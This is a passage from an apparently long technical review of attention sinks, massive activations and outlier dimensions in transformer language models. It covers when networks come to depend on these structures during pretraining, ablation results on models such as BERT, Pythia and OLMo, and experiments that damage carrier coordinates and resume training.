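Forcing the sink to form early improved accuracy by about two points in the shorter runs, and gated attention produced the same gain with almost no sinks. Peng and colleagues take the first result as evidence that early sinks help pretraining, but the second means the benefit can't come from the sink itself. Both methods may give heads a reliable way to switch off early in training, which would explain both results.

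By 100 billion tokens, when the ordinary model had formed its own sinks, the benefit on these five tests had nearly disappeared. Peng and colleagues write that forced sinks with 32 coordinates still consistently outperform the ordinary model, but the average advantage is less than 0.1 points, and the ordinary model scores higher at one of the three checkpoints. On LAMBADA, which these averages exclude, the same forced-sink model beat the ordinary model by about 1.4 points, but the gated model beat the ordinary model by about 2.5. The reserved coordinates also change more than when the sink forms, since they give the first position its own part of every layer's input. The experiment is better evidence that forced sinks help early in training than that models have a lasting need for them.

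### An outlier that returns in a separate channel

Vemula tested another version of the artifact theory. A standard residual stream serves as both working memory and the place from which the model reads its final answer. If massive activations are a makeshift solution to the conflict between these two roles, they should become unnecessary when the roles are separated.

Vemula's models therefore have two streams. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream $D$, but can only add to an answer stream $C$:

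$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

The gate $c_\ell$ controls how much layer $\ell$ adds, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone.

The outlier reappeared in the answer stream of both the 160-million-parameter and 290-million-parameter models. The table shows results for the larger model. The ratio is the average magnitude of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate. The concentration is the largest coordinate's magnitude at the first token divided by its average magnitude over all tokens.

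| Model and stream | Ratio | Concentration at first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Two streams, scratch | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Two streams, answer | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Two streams, answer, stronger pressure to add rarely | 6.3 | 4.69 |

All the models had similar perplexity, from 55.4 to 57.7. Penalizing additions to the answer stream concentrated the outlier further on the first token rather than removing it, and the same coordinate was the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%. Vemula concludes that the network relies on this structure and rebuilds it in whichever stream it reads the answer from.

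A simpler explanation for the return is that an outlier in the scratch stream could leak into the answer stream without being useful there. The largest coordinate was number 22 in both streams, and the map $P$ starts training as a plain copy. The layers also still used softmax attention, which is one of the main reasons sinks form. The design separated memory from output, but it did not give heads another way to switch off.

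The table also weakens the case for necessity. The standard model's outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so the two-stream model was not rebuilding a feature the standard model had. The model with normalized queries and keys had an even weaker signal at the first token and about the same perplexity. Vemula trained only one model per setting, and the larger models had worse perplexity than the smaller ones (about 56 compared with 41), so comparing the two sizes does not reliably show the effect of scale.

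These measurements show that the outlier is present in the answer stream. Ablating coordinate 22 there, with a matched control, would show whether the model uses it. Training the two-stream design with gated attention would then test whether the need for an off switch fully explains the outlier. If the outlier still returned and removing it still did damage, that need could not be the whole reason.

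## When does the network begin to depend on them?

An outlier dimension can exist for thousands of training steps before removing it would harm the network. Finding when a network begins to depend on such a structure requires ablations at successive checkpoints, and few researchers have run them. The clearest series for outlier dimensions uses BERT, and a shorter one uses Pythia 12B.

### Why each checkpoint needs its own control

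A young network may be fragile in ways that a mature one is not, so a random control at the end of training can't replace one at the start. Suppose removing a particular coordinate raises the loss by 0.30 early in training and by 0.50 at the end, while removing a random coordinate raises it by 0.28 early on and by only 0.01 at the end. Subtracting the random control shows that dependence on the particular coordinate has grown from 0.02 to 0.49, a much larger change than the uncorrected rise from 0.30 to 0.50.

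How much accuracy a checkpoint loses also depends on how far above chance it scored to begin with. A classifier choosing among three answers gets about 33% right by guessing, so a checkpoint that scores 35% can't lose much accuracy whatever we remove from it.

Researchers also have to decide which coordinates to track. They can take the largest coordinates of the finished model and follow them back through training, which shows when the network came to depend on those particular coordinates. Or they can pick the largest coordinates afresh at each checkpoint, which shows when the network came to depend on its largest coordinates, whichever they were. The two dates can differ if a function moves from one coordinate to another during training.

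Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 48 normalization parameters of the two outlier dimensions in a fully trained BERT-base, which raised its loss on predicting masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 random parameters instead gave a loss of 2.31, averaged over 1,000 draws. Zeroing the 24 largest biases anywhere in the network, together with the matching scales, gave 3.42, about half the increase caused by zeroing the outlier parameters. The size of the parameters alone may therefore explain a good part of the effect, although some of the largest biases probably belong to the outlier dimensions.

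### The BERT checkpoints

Puccetti and colleagues used public checkpoints of BERT-base that Google researchers had saved every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000, then every 100,000 steps up to 2 million. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI, the sentence-pair test, and measured its accuracy with and without the outlier dimensions. This copy of BERT has its outliers in coordinates 218 and 674, and they report the same two at every checkpoint. Their definition of an outlier includes damage to accuracy, so for the early checkpoints this finding can only refer to the outliers' size.

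Removing coordinate 218, either alone or together with 674, began to clearly hurt the network after step 80,000. Removing 674 alone made no clear difference at that point. Puccetti and colleagues infer from the later curves that 674 became important only after much more training. If both coordinates were already large at the first checkpoints, the network had them for tens of thousands of steps before it depended on either one.

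Up to step 1 million, the full model's accuracy kept rising, reaching 83.5%, while its accuracy without the outliers kept falling. Over the next million steps, the full model gained only about one more point. Accuracy without coordinate 218, or without both outliers, slowly rose again, though it often jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the series with the same starting weights for the classifier at every checkpoint and saw the same jumps, so differences in starting weights don't explain them.

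The partial recovery suggests that dependence can weaken with more pretraining, but it comes from a noisy series on one training run. Google had released checkpoints from four other runs, so the experiment could have been repeated. The series also lacks a random control at each checkpoint. Random removals had no effect on the finished BERT, which suggests they would have had little effect at the late checkpoints but is weaker evidence about step 80,000.

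Fine-tuning also makes the date less certain. Each checkpoint was fine-tuned on MNLI for four epochs with its outliers in place, so the results measure how much the fine-tuned classifier relies on them, and some of that reliance could have developed during fine-tuning. Measuring masked-word loss on the checkpoints before fine-tuning would have avoided this problem. It is less of a concern that some checkpoints might have had too little accuracy to lose, since even a BERT with random weights can learn tasks like this fairly well from fine-tuning alone, as Kovaleva and colleagues note.

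BERT's design is old, and these dates don't carry over to current language models. But the series shows that an outlier's size and the network's dependence on it can develop on different schedules, and that two outliers in the same network can become important at different times.

### Pythia 12B grows to need its output outliers

*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* contains a similar series for a model that reads left to right. Macocco and colleagues zeroed the outlier dimensions in the last layer of Pythia 12B, which push its predictions towards common words, and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. They didn't need to fine-tune the model because it is already trained to predict the next token. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

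| Step | Tokens (billions) | Outliers | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers removed | Share of accuracy lost | Increase in distinct tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 0% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 7 | 26.4% | 26.5% | 0% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 22 | 29.6% | 29.4% | 1% | 6% |
| 4,000 | 8 | 38 | 31.1% | 30.7% | 1% | 11% |
| 16,000 | 34 | 22 | 37.6% | 34.3% | 9% | 27% |
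| 64,000 | 134 | 21 | 41.1% | 35.7% | 13% | 42% |
| 143,000 (end) | 300 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 20% | 48% |

Macocco and colleagues date the effect on accuracy to steps 3,000 to 4,000, when the outliers multiply. At step 3,000, though, removing the outliers makes the model get only about 100 fewer of the 50,000 test passages right. Between steps 4,000 and 16,000, the number of outliers fell from 38 to 22 while the drop in accuracy from removing them grew from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the number of outliers is a poor measure of how much the model depends on them. The share of accuracy lost also grew, so the larger drop isn't just a result of the model having more accuracy to lose.

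The outliers changed the model's output before they mattered much to its accuracy. At step 4,000, the model predicted 11% more distinct tokens when they were removed, but lost only 1% of its accuracy. The network was already using the outliers to favour common words.

Macocco and colleagues identified the outliers anew at each checkpoint, so their results don't track one fixed set. Of the 38 outliers at step 4,000, only 11 were still outliers at the end. Between step 64,000 and the end, the performance drop from removing the outliers grew from 5.4 to 8.7 points, but 18 dimensions also joined the set. Some of that increase could come from the new outliers rather than from a growing dependence on the older ones. The main table of checkpoints also doesn't include results for removing a matching set of random dimensions, although doing so hardly affected the finished models.

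The choice of zero as the replacement value probably matters. These outliers add a nearly constant bias towards common words, so setting them to their average values might do much less harm than zeroing them, as it does for massive activations. If so, the growing harm from zeroing them would mean that the network had come to rely on a constant offset, rather than on any information these coordinates carry about a particular text.

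None of this establishes when the networks begin to depend on attention sinks. The last layer of these models has no massive activations by the strict test of An and colleagues, and its outliers affect the output directly, without passing through attention.

### Heads that retire into sinks

A network can also stop depending on an attention head. Xu found heads that copied repeated patterns early in training, then lost that ability and became a different kind of head. To test whether the network still needed them, Xu zeroed their outputs and measured how often the model could continue a repeated pattern in random tokens. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, in four to eight separate draws.

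The z-score in the table is the difference between the effect at the end of training and the average effect of the random removals, divided by the spread of those random effects. A strongly negative score means the heads mattered more than random ones.

| Heads removed | Role at the end of training | Change in accuracy at formation | Change at the end | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three early copying heads | Sinks | −10.2 points | +0.3 points | +1.0 |
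| Pythia 1B, final copying heads | Copying | – | −3.8 points | −2.9 |
| OLMoE, early copying head in layer 10 | Sink | – | −0.3 points | −1.1 |
| OLMoE, early copying head in layer 6 | Finds duplicates | – | −3.1 points | −5.5 |
| OLMoE, head in layer 3 that never copied | Finds duplicates | – | −3.2 points | −5.6 |

Removing the three Pythia heads caused a drop of 10.2 points when they first formed and no drop at the end of training, when each gave the first token 83 to 184 times a uniform share of attention. The OLMoE head that turned into a sink was also dispensable. The OLMoE head in layer 6 had lost its copying pattern just as completely, but it still mattered because it now attended from each token to that token's previous occurrence, which is a step in copying a pattern. The layer 3 head supports this explanation, since it only ever attended to previous occurrences and removing it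 did as much harm as removing the layer 6 head.

The drop from 10.2 points to zero overstates the change. By the end of training, the models continued only about 4% to 5% of these random patterns correctly, so no removal could have lowered accuracy by 10 points. It is safer to compare heads within the final checkpoint, where removing Pythia's current copying heads lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, most of what was left, while removing the retired heads did not lower it.

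Xu tested these groups only at formation and at the end of training, so the results don't show when between those points the heads became dispensable. A head might have stopped copying before its attention moved to the sink, or it might have stopped because its attention moved there. The test also measures only copying on random tokens, and a head that is idle there could still be active on ordinary text. The evidence that heads become dispensable comes from four heads in two training runs.

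Once a head became a sink head, it remained one at every later checkpoint Xu sampled, at every threshold Xu tried. The number of heads passing the test for attention to the first token grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Other kinds of head are less stable. In OLMoE, 22 heads stopped attending mainly to their own token and 29 started, raising the total from 37 to 44. Xu's checkpoints are often tens or hundreds of billions of tokens apart, so a head could have stopped being a sink head and become one again between them.

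Xu doesn't explain why sink heads stay put, but the softmax function offers a plausible reason. Let $a_j$ be the attention a head gives to token $j$, $v_j$ that token's value vector, $y$ the head's output, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient on the token's attention score $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = a_j\, g\cdot(v_j - y)$$

A token that gets almost no attention therefore has almost no gradient on its score, even if attending to it would help. In the 64-token example, the sink makes the factor $a_j$ nearly 50 times smaller for an ordinary token. This would make it hard for a dormant head to learn a new function. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because Adam cancels much of the difference in gradient size, and a head that is still active on some texts keeps getting strong gradients from those texts.

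### Why a network can lose its sink heads but not its sink token

Removing the token that sink heads attend to can ruin a model, as it did with Llama-2-13B and with some models that were always trained with BOS. This seems odd if sink heads are idle, but Sok and colleagues conclude that the token can be essential to the network as a whole while many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

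In one experiment, heads were removed one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and each model was scored on the MMLU exam benchmark. Removing a head with a high sink score left accuracy close to the original in all three models. Removing a head with a low sink score had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Both results make sense in the 64-token example. Removing the head takes away an output only 2% the size of the average value vector, whereas removing the sink token adds the missing 98%. The second change is about 47 times as large ($e^8/63$) and happens in every sink head at once. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 900 sink heads, all of which could start adding noise if the sink disappeared.

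Removing many sink heads together does more harm than removing one. The table shows the results after Sok and colleagues removed the heads with the highest sink scores at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, with no further training. The multiple-choice column averages eight tests, and GSM8K consists of multi-step grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Multiple choice | Perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
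| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 7.7 → 11.2 | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1% → 31.7% |

Sink heads look redundant on the multiple-choice questions, where scores barely changed, but Qwen3-4B lost nearly two thirds of its score on the maths problems. The model generates many tokens to solve a maths problem, and an error in one can spoil everything after it, so small disturbances may add up. Some of the heads may also have been needed for this kind of task.

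A head with a high sink score can still be active on some tokens, because the score is an average. Suppose a head gives the first token 98% of its attention on 70% of tokens and none on the rest. Its score is about 0.69, which looks like a strong sink, even though the head is fully active on the other 30% of tokens.

Attention layers are redundant only up to a point. To cut Gemma-3-4B's parameters by 12.5% by removing only attention layers, Sok and colleagues had to delete 23 of the 34, starting with those that attended most to BOS. Perplexity rose to about 2.5 million, and the average multiple-choice score fell to 33.1%, close to guessing. Deleting four complete layers, including their feed-forward blocks, removed as many parameters but left the average score at 58.9%.

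Sok and colleagues compared their choice of heads with two other pruning rules, one based on weight size and one based on both weight size and activations. Pruning Gemma-3-4B at the 12.5% ratio left averages of 54.3% and 59.4% under these rules, compared with 64.1% when sink heads were removed. This is good evidence that sink scores identify expendable heads better than those rules do. Neither rule picks heads at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much better sink scores are than random selection.

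If this explanation is right, removing the sink token should do less damage to a model that has already lost many of its sink heads, because fewer heads are left to start adding noise. Nobody seems to have tested this. By the same reasoning, dependence on the token should grow during pretraining as more heads become sink heads. In Pythia 1B, most of that growth would come after 6 billion tokens, because only 11% of heads were sink heads at that point.

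### The missing series for sinks and massive activations

Researchers have shown that a finished model can collapse without its massive activations or without the sink token, but they have not shown when in training this becomes true. No one seems to have published a series of ablations across pretraining for either one.

Public checkpoints make the experiment possible, but it needs care. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Pythia 410M builds up its massive activation at several depths. Cancelling the contribution at one depth only partly undid the compression of the hidden states, while cancelling all of them removed it entirely. A researcher who tracked only one contribution through training could underestimate the dependence, or date it too late if the others compensated at first.

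The same gap exists for super weights, which are single weights that produce enormous activations and whose removal can ruin a model's output. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) looked for them in a fully trained OLMo 1B by recording which weights caused the largest spikes in the feed-forward blocks. Of the 58 weights that did so in at least one of 1,000 text samples, nine did so in every sample. These nine would be easy to study over the course of training, since OLMo 1B has frequent public checkpoints and the ablation would only require zeroing nine numbers.

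The nearest thing to a timeline in a recent model comes from Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, and it uses an estimate in place of an ablation. They studied the channels of feed-forward blocks, the intermediate values that each block computes before writing to the residual stream. If a channel has value $u_i$ and the loss has gradient $s_i$ with respect to it, their estimate of the harm from switching it off is

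$$\mathrm{LP}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i s_i)^2\big]$$

A channel scores high if its activation is large at the same tokens where the loss is sensitive to it. One backward pass scores every channel, so the measurement is practical to repeat at many checkpoints.

Across ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from about 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, the share of the total estimated harm from the top 1% of channels in each layer rose from 18.6% to 71.7%. The network came to depend on a small number of channels. The top 1% at the earliest checkpoint overlapped with the final top 1% by 0.5%, as expected for two random sets of that size. Tracking only the final channels would therefore have missed the ones that mattered most early in training.

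Ablations of a finished model support the estimate. When Cherilyn and Safaai removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward channels, including the top-scoring ones, perplexity rose from 6.2 to more than 800,000. When they removed half but spared the top-scoring channels, it was about 55. But these channels overlap only weakly with the ones that have the largest activations, so the timeline shows when the network becomes fragile in general, not when it begins to depend on massive activations.

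*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ran roughly the reverse of an ablation. It took a Pythia checkpoint from before the model gained some ability and replaced one head's attention weights with those from a later checkpoint, while keeping the head's earlier value vectors. It then measured the change in the probability of the correct next token. Many of the heads with the largest effects were sinks or were becoming sinks, especially at early checkpoints. The study filtered these heads out because it was looking for the heads behind new abilities.

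The discarded heads are the most relevant to the question of dependence. Their effects may be large because switching those heads off would already benefit the young network. But the effects could also be large because the first token's value vector has not yet shrunk at the earlier checkpoint, so the swap adds that vector to the output at nearly full strength. Repeating the swap with the first token's value vector set to zero would distinguish the two explanations.

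## When is the location settled, and does training rebuild what is removed?

Which coordinates carry a massive activation is a matter of chance, and it is settled early in training, within about 5,000 steps in the two models that McClendon and colleagues tracked. When they zeroed one of these coordinates partway through training and then resumed, the massive activation returned in the same coordinate. No one seems to have tested whether another coordinate would carry it instead if the original stayed blocked.

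### Chance picks the carriers

A transformer's design treats all coordinates of the residual stream alike. If we swapped coordinates 357 and 358 in every weight that reads or writes them, the network would compute the same function. Adam would also train it in the same way, because a swap only relabels coordinates, although Adam is sensitive to rotations, which blend them. So which coordinate becomes a carrier must depend on a source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the training text.

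Comparing published models of different sizes can't test this. Sun, Chen and colleagues found the carriers of LLaMA2-13B in coordinates 2100 and 4743, but LLaMA2-7B has only 4,096 coordinates, so it could not have used 4743. The test needs repeat runs of the same model size. *PolyPythias* (2025) supplied them by adding 45 runs to the Pythia collection, which gives five model sizes ten runs each. Runs of the same size differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

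McClendon and colleagues compared three of the 410-million-parameter runs and trained their own 51-million-parameter model twice. The table lists the three largest coordinates at the sink token.

| Model | Seed | Largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia 410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia 410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

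No two of the three Pythia runs share a carrier, which would happen about 97% of the time if each run's three carriers were drawn at random from the 1,024 coordinates. The two 51M runs share one carrier, coordinate 399. By chance, about one in 57 such pairs would share a carrier. Since the coordinates start out interchangeable, the repeat is probably a coincidence, unless the two runs had some starting weights in common.

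The seed affected which coordinates became large, how many did (from one to three), the layer where they first appeared, and the position of the sink token.

Some of this randomness may already be present before training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, ran 10,000 random sequences through an untrained transformer and recorded which coordinate was largest in the last layer. A few coordinates were largest far more often than the rest. The 50 most favoured outputs still correlated weakly with their untrained values after the model was trained on web text.

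In another test, Li and colleagues could match trained models to their own starting weights but not to those of other models, even when the models had seen the same data in the same order. The starting weights therefore leave a lasting trace that is separate from the effect of the data. We don't know whether this trace determines the carriers of massive activations, because the study did not track them. Pythia's checkpoints include the untrained network, so researchers could check whether the eventual carriers already rank unusually high at step 0.

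### Regular timing, irregular places

Other parts of a transformer also develop on a regular schedule but in unpredictable places. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed heads that attend to the previous token through nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. The heads emerged around step 1,000, and one curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation in the strongest such head's attention. The heads' positions varied much more. The growth curves that Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted to massive activations are similarly regular, even though chance determines which coordinates those activations appear in.

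The number of parts that share a job can also vary between runs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared ten runs of Pythia 160M on completing a sentence with the right name. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate. A single head could carry the answer in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three needed three. In the tenth, no pair was enough, and the smallest working set the search found had five heads.

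These heads perform a language task, so they are only indirect evidence about carriers. But they show why it is risky to generalize from one run. A researcher who removed the best single head would have concluded that the task depends on one component in some runs and on none in others.

### The leaders settle within a few thousand steps

In the default run of Pythia 410M, the three final carriers were already the three largest coordinates at about step 4,000 and remained so until training ended at step 143,000. Their location was therefore settled after less than 3% of training, or about 8 billion tokens. This was about 3,000 steps after attention sinks and large first-token vectors appeared in the model, at around step 1,000.

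The rest of the ranking took longer to settle. The coordinates' ranks at step 8,000 had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with their final ranks, where 1 would mean an identical order. The fourth-ranked coordinate held its place for a while and then collapsed. Size at step 4,000 was enough to identify the final three, but not to predict the fourth's collapse.

A coordinate that leads early in training may not lead at the end. In the 51M model, the lead passed from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, which held it from about step 5,000 until training ended at step 40,000. At the end, coordinate 308 was still third, but 221 had dropped out of the top three.

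The location settled after a similar number of steps in both models, but after very different amounts of text. The 51M model trained on about 49,000 tokens per step, so it had processed about 250 million tokens by step 5,000. Pythia had processed about 34 times as many by step 4,000. The number of weight updates may matter more than the amount of text, although the models also differ in size, architecture and learning rate.

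The carriers did not depend on the text used to find them, since the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages.

### The other large coordinates fade

After the carriers had settled, the sink token's vector continued to concentrate on them. Its squared norm is the sum of its squared coordinates, so the share held by the top three, $a$, $b$ and $c$, is

$$\frac{x_a^2 + x_b^2 + x_c^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

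In Pythia 410M, the share of the squared norm held by three of the 1,024 coordinates grew from 0.55 at step 16,000 to 0.99 at step 143,000.

The share rose partly because the top three coordinates grew, before declining slightly, and partly because the other large coordinates shrank, each at a different time. The top three gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so the change was not simply a transfer of a fixed total, which would give a ratio of 1.

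McClendon and colleagues also measured how much larger the carriers are than the coordinates just below them. Their measure, isolation, is the largest ratio between consecutive coordinates when the 15 largest are ranked by magnitude. If the largest magnitudes are 300, 280, 250, 240 and 225, isolation is 280/250, or 1.12. If the fourth falls to 15 and the fifth to 14, isolation rises to 250/15, or about 17.

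In Pythia 410M, the carriers' isolation, meaning their lead over the next-largest coordinates, rose from near 1 to about 17 and was still growing when training stopped. The ratio of the largest coordinate to the median had mostly levelled off by around step 10,000. The identity of the carriers and their size relative to a typical coordinate thus settle at different times, both before their isolation does.

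The 51M model never reached this stage. Its eight largest coordinates all kept 78% to 89% of their peak magnitudes, with no split between those that stayed large and those that shrank. It was trained far less than Pythia, so its training may have ended too early for a split to appear.

Why the third coordinate survives and the fourth collapses is still unknown. McClendon and colleagues checked several possible reasons:

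- **A weaker push from the optimizer.** AdamW's outward push was about as strong on coordinates that later collapsed as on those that survived.
- **Starved gradients.** If the sink token's growing RMS were cutting off the learning signal, gradients on the weights behind a collapsing coordinate should have fallen in proportion to 1/RMS. They stayed comparable to those of the survivors.
- **A limit set by attention.** If carriers stopped being useful once the sink had enough attention, the number of survivors should be related to total sink attention. Across repeat runs of Pythia 70M and 160M, the correlation was about zero.

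### Why removing one carrier at a time misleads

To test how much the sink depends on its carriers, McClendon and colleagues zeroed coordinates in Pythia 410M at step 16,000. They zeroed each coordinate at the embedding and after every layer so that no layer could write it back. They then measured the average attention from later tokens to the first token of a 256-token text, across all heads and layers.

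Removing a single carrier lowered this average by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the individual effects. Removing random coordinates had a negligible effect.

The softmax function can produce such a gap. In the 64-token example, suppose the sink token's score is 9, with three carriers contributing 3 each. The sink then receives 99.2% of the attention. Removing one carrier lowers the score to 6 and the attention to 86.5%, a loss of about 13 percentage points. Removing all three lowers the score to 0 and the attention to 1.6%, a loss of nearly 98 points, which is about two and a half times the sum of the three single losses. Normalization also partly offsets the removal of a single carrier, because it lowers the token's RMS and so enlarges the other two.

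Removing carriers one at a time would therefore make it seem that the sink hardly depends on any of them. Similarly, removing BERT's two outlier dimensions one at a time led to an underestimate of the damage from removing both.

Even the drop of 0.08 may understate how much the finished model's sinks depend on the carriers. At step 16,000, the other coordinates still held 45% of the sink token's squared norm, and some of them may have sustained the sink. By the end of training they held almost nothing, so the same removal could weaken the sinks far more. The drop in attention also does not show how much worse the model becomes at predicting text, which would require measuring its prediction loss.

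### Damaging a carrier and resuming training

To test whether training restores a damaged carrier, McClendon and colleagues made several copies of a checkpoint of the 51M model. They multiplied the weights that write the carrier by 0 in one copy and by 2 in another, and left a third unchanged. They had to change these weights in every layer because several layers write the same coordinate.

All the copies then trained on the same batches in the same order, at the learning rate the model had when it was copied. Each trained for 200 to 300 steps, or about 10 to 15 million tokens. The unchanged copy is needed because carriers grow or shrink during ordinary training, so the gap between two copies can close even if the damaged carrier isn't recovering.

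Training rebuilt the carrier after it was zeroed. When the carrier was doubled instead, training shrank it back toward its earlier size, though this test was run while the massive activation was already declining.

Weight decay can't explain the return towards the old size. At the highest learning rate in this run, 0.0006, and a decay of 0.1, it removes 0.006% of a weight per step, or less than 2% over 300 steps, while undoing a doubling takes a 50% cut. McClendon and colleagues also report that both responses occurred independently of weight decay. The return must therefore have come mainly from the gradients of the loss.

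The zeroed carrier probably returns because restoring its old value is the quickest way to lower the loss again. Zeroing the weights that write a coordinate leaves all the weights that read it intact, so the heads' keys and the learned normalization scales are still fitted to a large value there. The experiment shows that training restores a carrier when its coordinate is still available, but it creates little pressure to use a different one.

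### Size matters more than which coordinate it is

The damaged carrier responded more strongly than a random coordinate did, but this does not show that training regulates the massive activation specifically. McClendon and colleagues chose the random coordinate because the weights behind it were as large as those behind the carrier. Weights of the same total size can produce a much smaller activation if their contributions partly cancel, and the random coordinate's activation was smaller than the carrier's.

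They therefore ran a second comparison, in which two changes raised the token's RMS by the same amount. In one copy, they doubled only the carrier. In another, they multiplied the 16 largest coordinates by a common factor, chosen to match the RMS increase from doubling the carrier.

In this model the carrier holds about a tenth of the token's squared norm, so doubling it raises the RMS by only about 14%. If the top 16 coordinates held 60% of the squared norm (an invented figure), enlarging each by 22% would raise the RMS by the same amount. Doubling the carrier changed the direction of the token's vector 11 times as much as the spread-out change did.

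After 300 steps, training had removed 73% of the excess RMS in the first copy and 71% in the second, but had pulled a small random coordinate back by only about 20%. The pull-back therefore seems to depend on the token's overall size and hardly at all on whether the excess is in the carrier.

The top 16 coordinates include the carrier itself, so a cleaner version would enlarge only the others. The matched comparison also covers only the pull-back, so it doesn't show that a zeroed carrier returns because of the token's overall size. That explanation seems unlikely in this model, because removing the carrier barely changes the RMS and slight growth in other coordinates could make up the difference.

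It is also unclear why training would counteract a larger RMS, since normalization removes the vector's overall size before each layer uses it. One possibility is that a late block cancels the massive activation by subtracting a fixed amount, as in Llama 2 7B, so doubling the activation would leave some of it in the final output. McClendon and colleagues looked for harm to the network's representations but did not isolate any.

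None of these controls would work in a fully trained Pythia model, where no other coordinate is close in size to the carriers. The damage experiments cover only the 51M model, whose large coordinates form a continuous range of sizes.

### A settled coordinate is not a settled role

A carrier's location can be settled even if its role could move to another coordinate. The role is what the large value does for the network, such as marking the sink token or raising that token's RMS. McClendon and colleagues argue that suppressing individual carriers may achieve little because the sink "will reconstitute on different coordinates", and they cite the differences between seeds as confirmation.

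The seed experiments show only that, before training began, many coordinates could have become carriers. After thousands of steps, the network's other weights have adapted to the coordinates that became carriers, so moving the role to different coordinates would mean changing many of those weights together. In the damage experiments, the value came back in its old place. McClendon and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test rebuilding when a carrier is "denied a home".

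In Vemula's two-stream model, an outlier reappeared in the protected answer stream, but the original coordinate stayed available in both streams, so the result doesn't fill this gap. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also lists the effect of suppressing dominant dimensions throughout pretraining as an open question.

### What happens when large values have nowhere to go

The closest experiments limit the size of every coordinate instead of blocking chosen carriers. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, the ordinary 2-billion-parameter model diverged when its residual stream was clipped at 100 but finished training when the limit was 1,000. In the run that finished, the loss spiked frequently and ended at 1.970 instead of 1.964.

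A network can partly get around such a limit by using more coordinates. The largest activation in the unclipped model is 6,000. Matching its squared size takes 36 coordinates at 1,000 each, which is feasible, but 3,600 coordinates at 100 each, which is more than most models of this size have. This could help explain why one limit was tolerable and the other was not, but confirming it would require counting the large coordinates in the clipped model.

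Penalizing large activations, as in *TWEO*, worked much better and improved GPT2-XL's perplexity from 13.84 to 12.39. The penalty divides every activation by 3, raises the result to the fourth power and takes the average.

The fourth-power penalty is smaller when a large value is spread across many activations. One activation of 100 has the same squared size as 100 activations of 10, but its penalty is 100 times as large. The penalized model might therefore have kept the role by spreading it across many coordinates, much as the outlier-free Muon model kept its sinks, or it might have done without the role. Measuring the sink token's RMS and the attention it receives would help distinguish the two possibilities.

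*DINOv3* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter vision model with outlier dimensions that are large at every image patch, and reports that penalizing their squared size during training lowered performance. This penalty is closer to blocking particular coordinates, but these outliers are not tied to a single sink token.

Constraining activations can also push large values into the weights. Nrusimha and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with learned limits on the inputs to each layer. The inputs became easy to store in 4 bits, but large values appeared instead in the weights that multiply the same outlier coordinates. The layer could preserve its output this way because an input of 1 with a weight of 10 contributes as much as an input of 10 with a weight of 1. Adding a penalty on extreme values in each layer's output prevented most of this shift.

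*A Unified View* contains the best evidence that a role can move during a single run. The researchers added the learned multipliers described earlier to a mixture-of-experts model with about 25 billion parameters. Large activations still appeared in the first tenth of training, but then shrank quickly. The multipliers started at an ordinary size and took time to grow, with one eventually exceeding 7. The researchers suggest that the network used large activations until the multipliers could do the same job. The early surge never appeared with a gate after normalization, which can rescale the vector from the start.

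In that experiment the network had an alternative from the beginning, and nothing blocked its original carriers. A direct test would train three copies of Pythia 410M from step 16,000 onwards: one with its three carriers held at zero, one with three random coordinates held at zero, and one left unchanged. If the role can move, the fourth-ranked coordinate might grow instead of collapsing. If attention to the sink recovered without any new large coordinate, the network would have learned to maintain the sink without a massive activation.

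## Can fine-tuning after pretraining undo the dependence?

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves attention sinks and outlier dimensions largely in place. If researchers first remove one of these structures, fine-tuning can repair most of the measured damage, even in a fully trained model. But the evidence for these repairs comes mostly from narrow tests, and it is often unclear whether the network no longer needs the structure's function or now performs it some other way.

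### Chat training hardly changes the sinks

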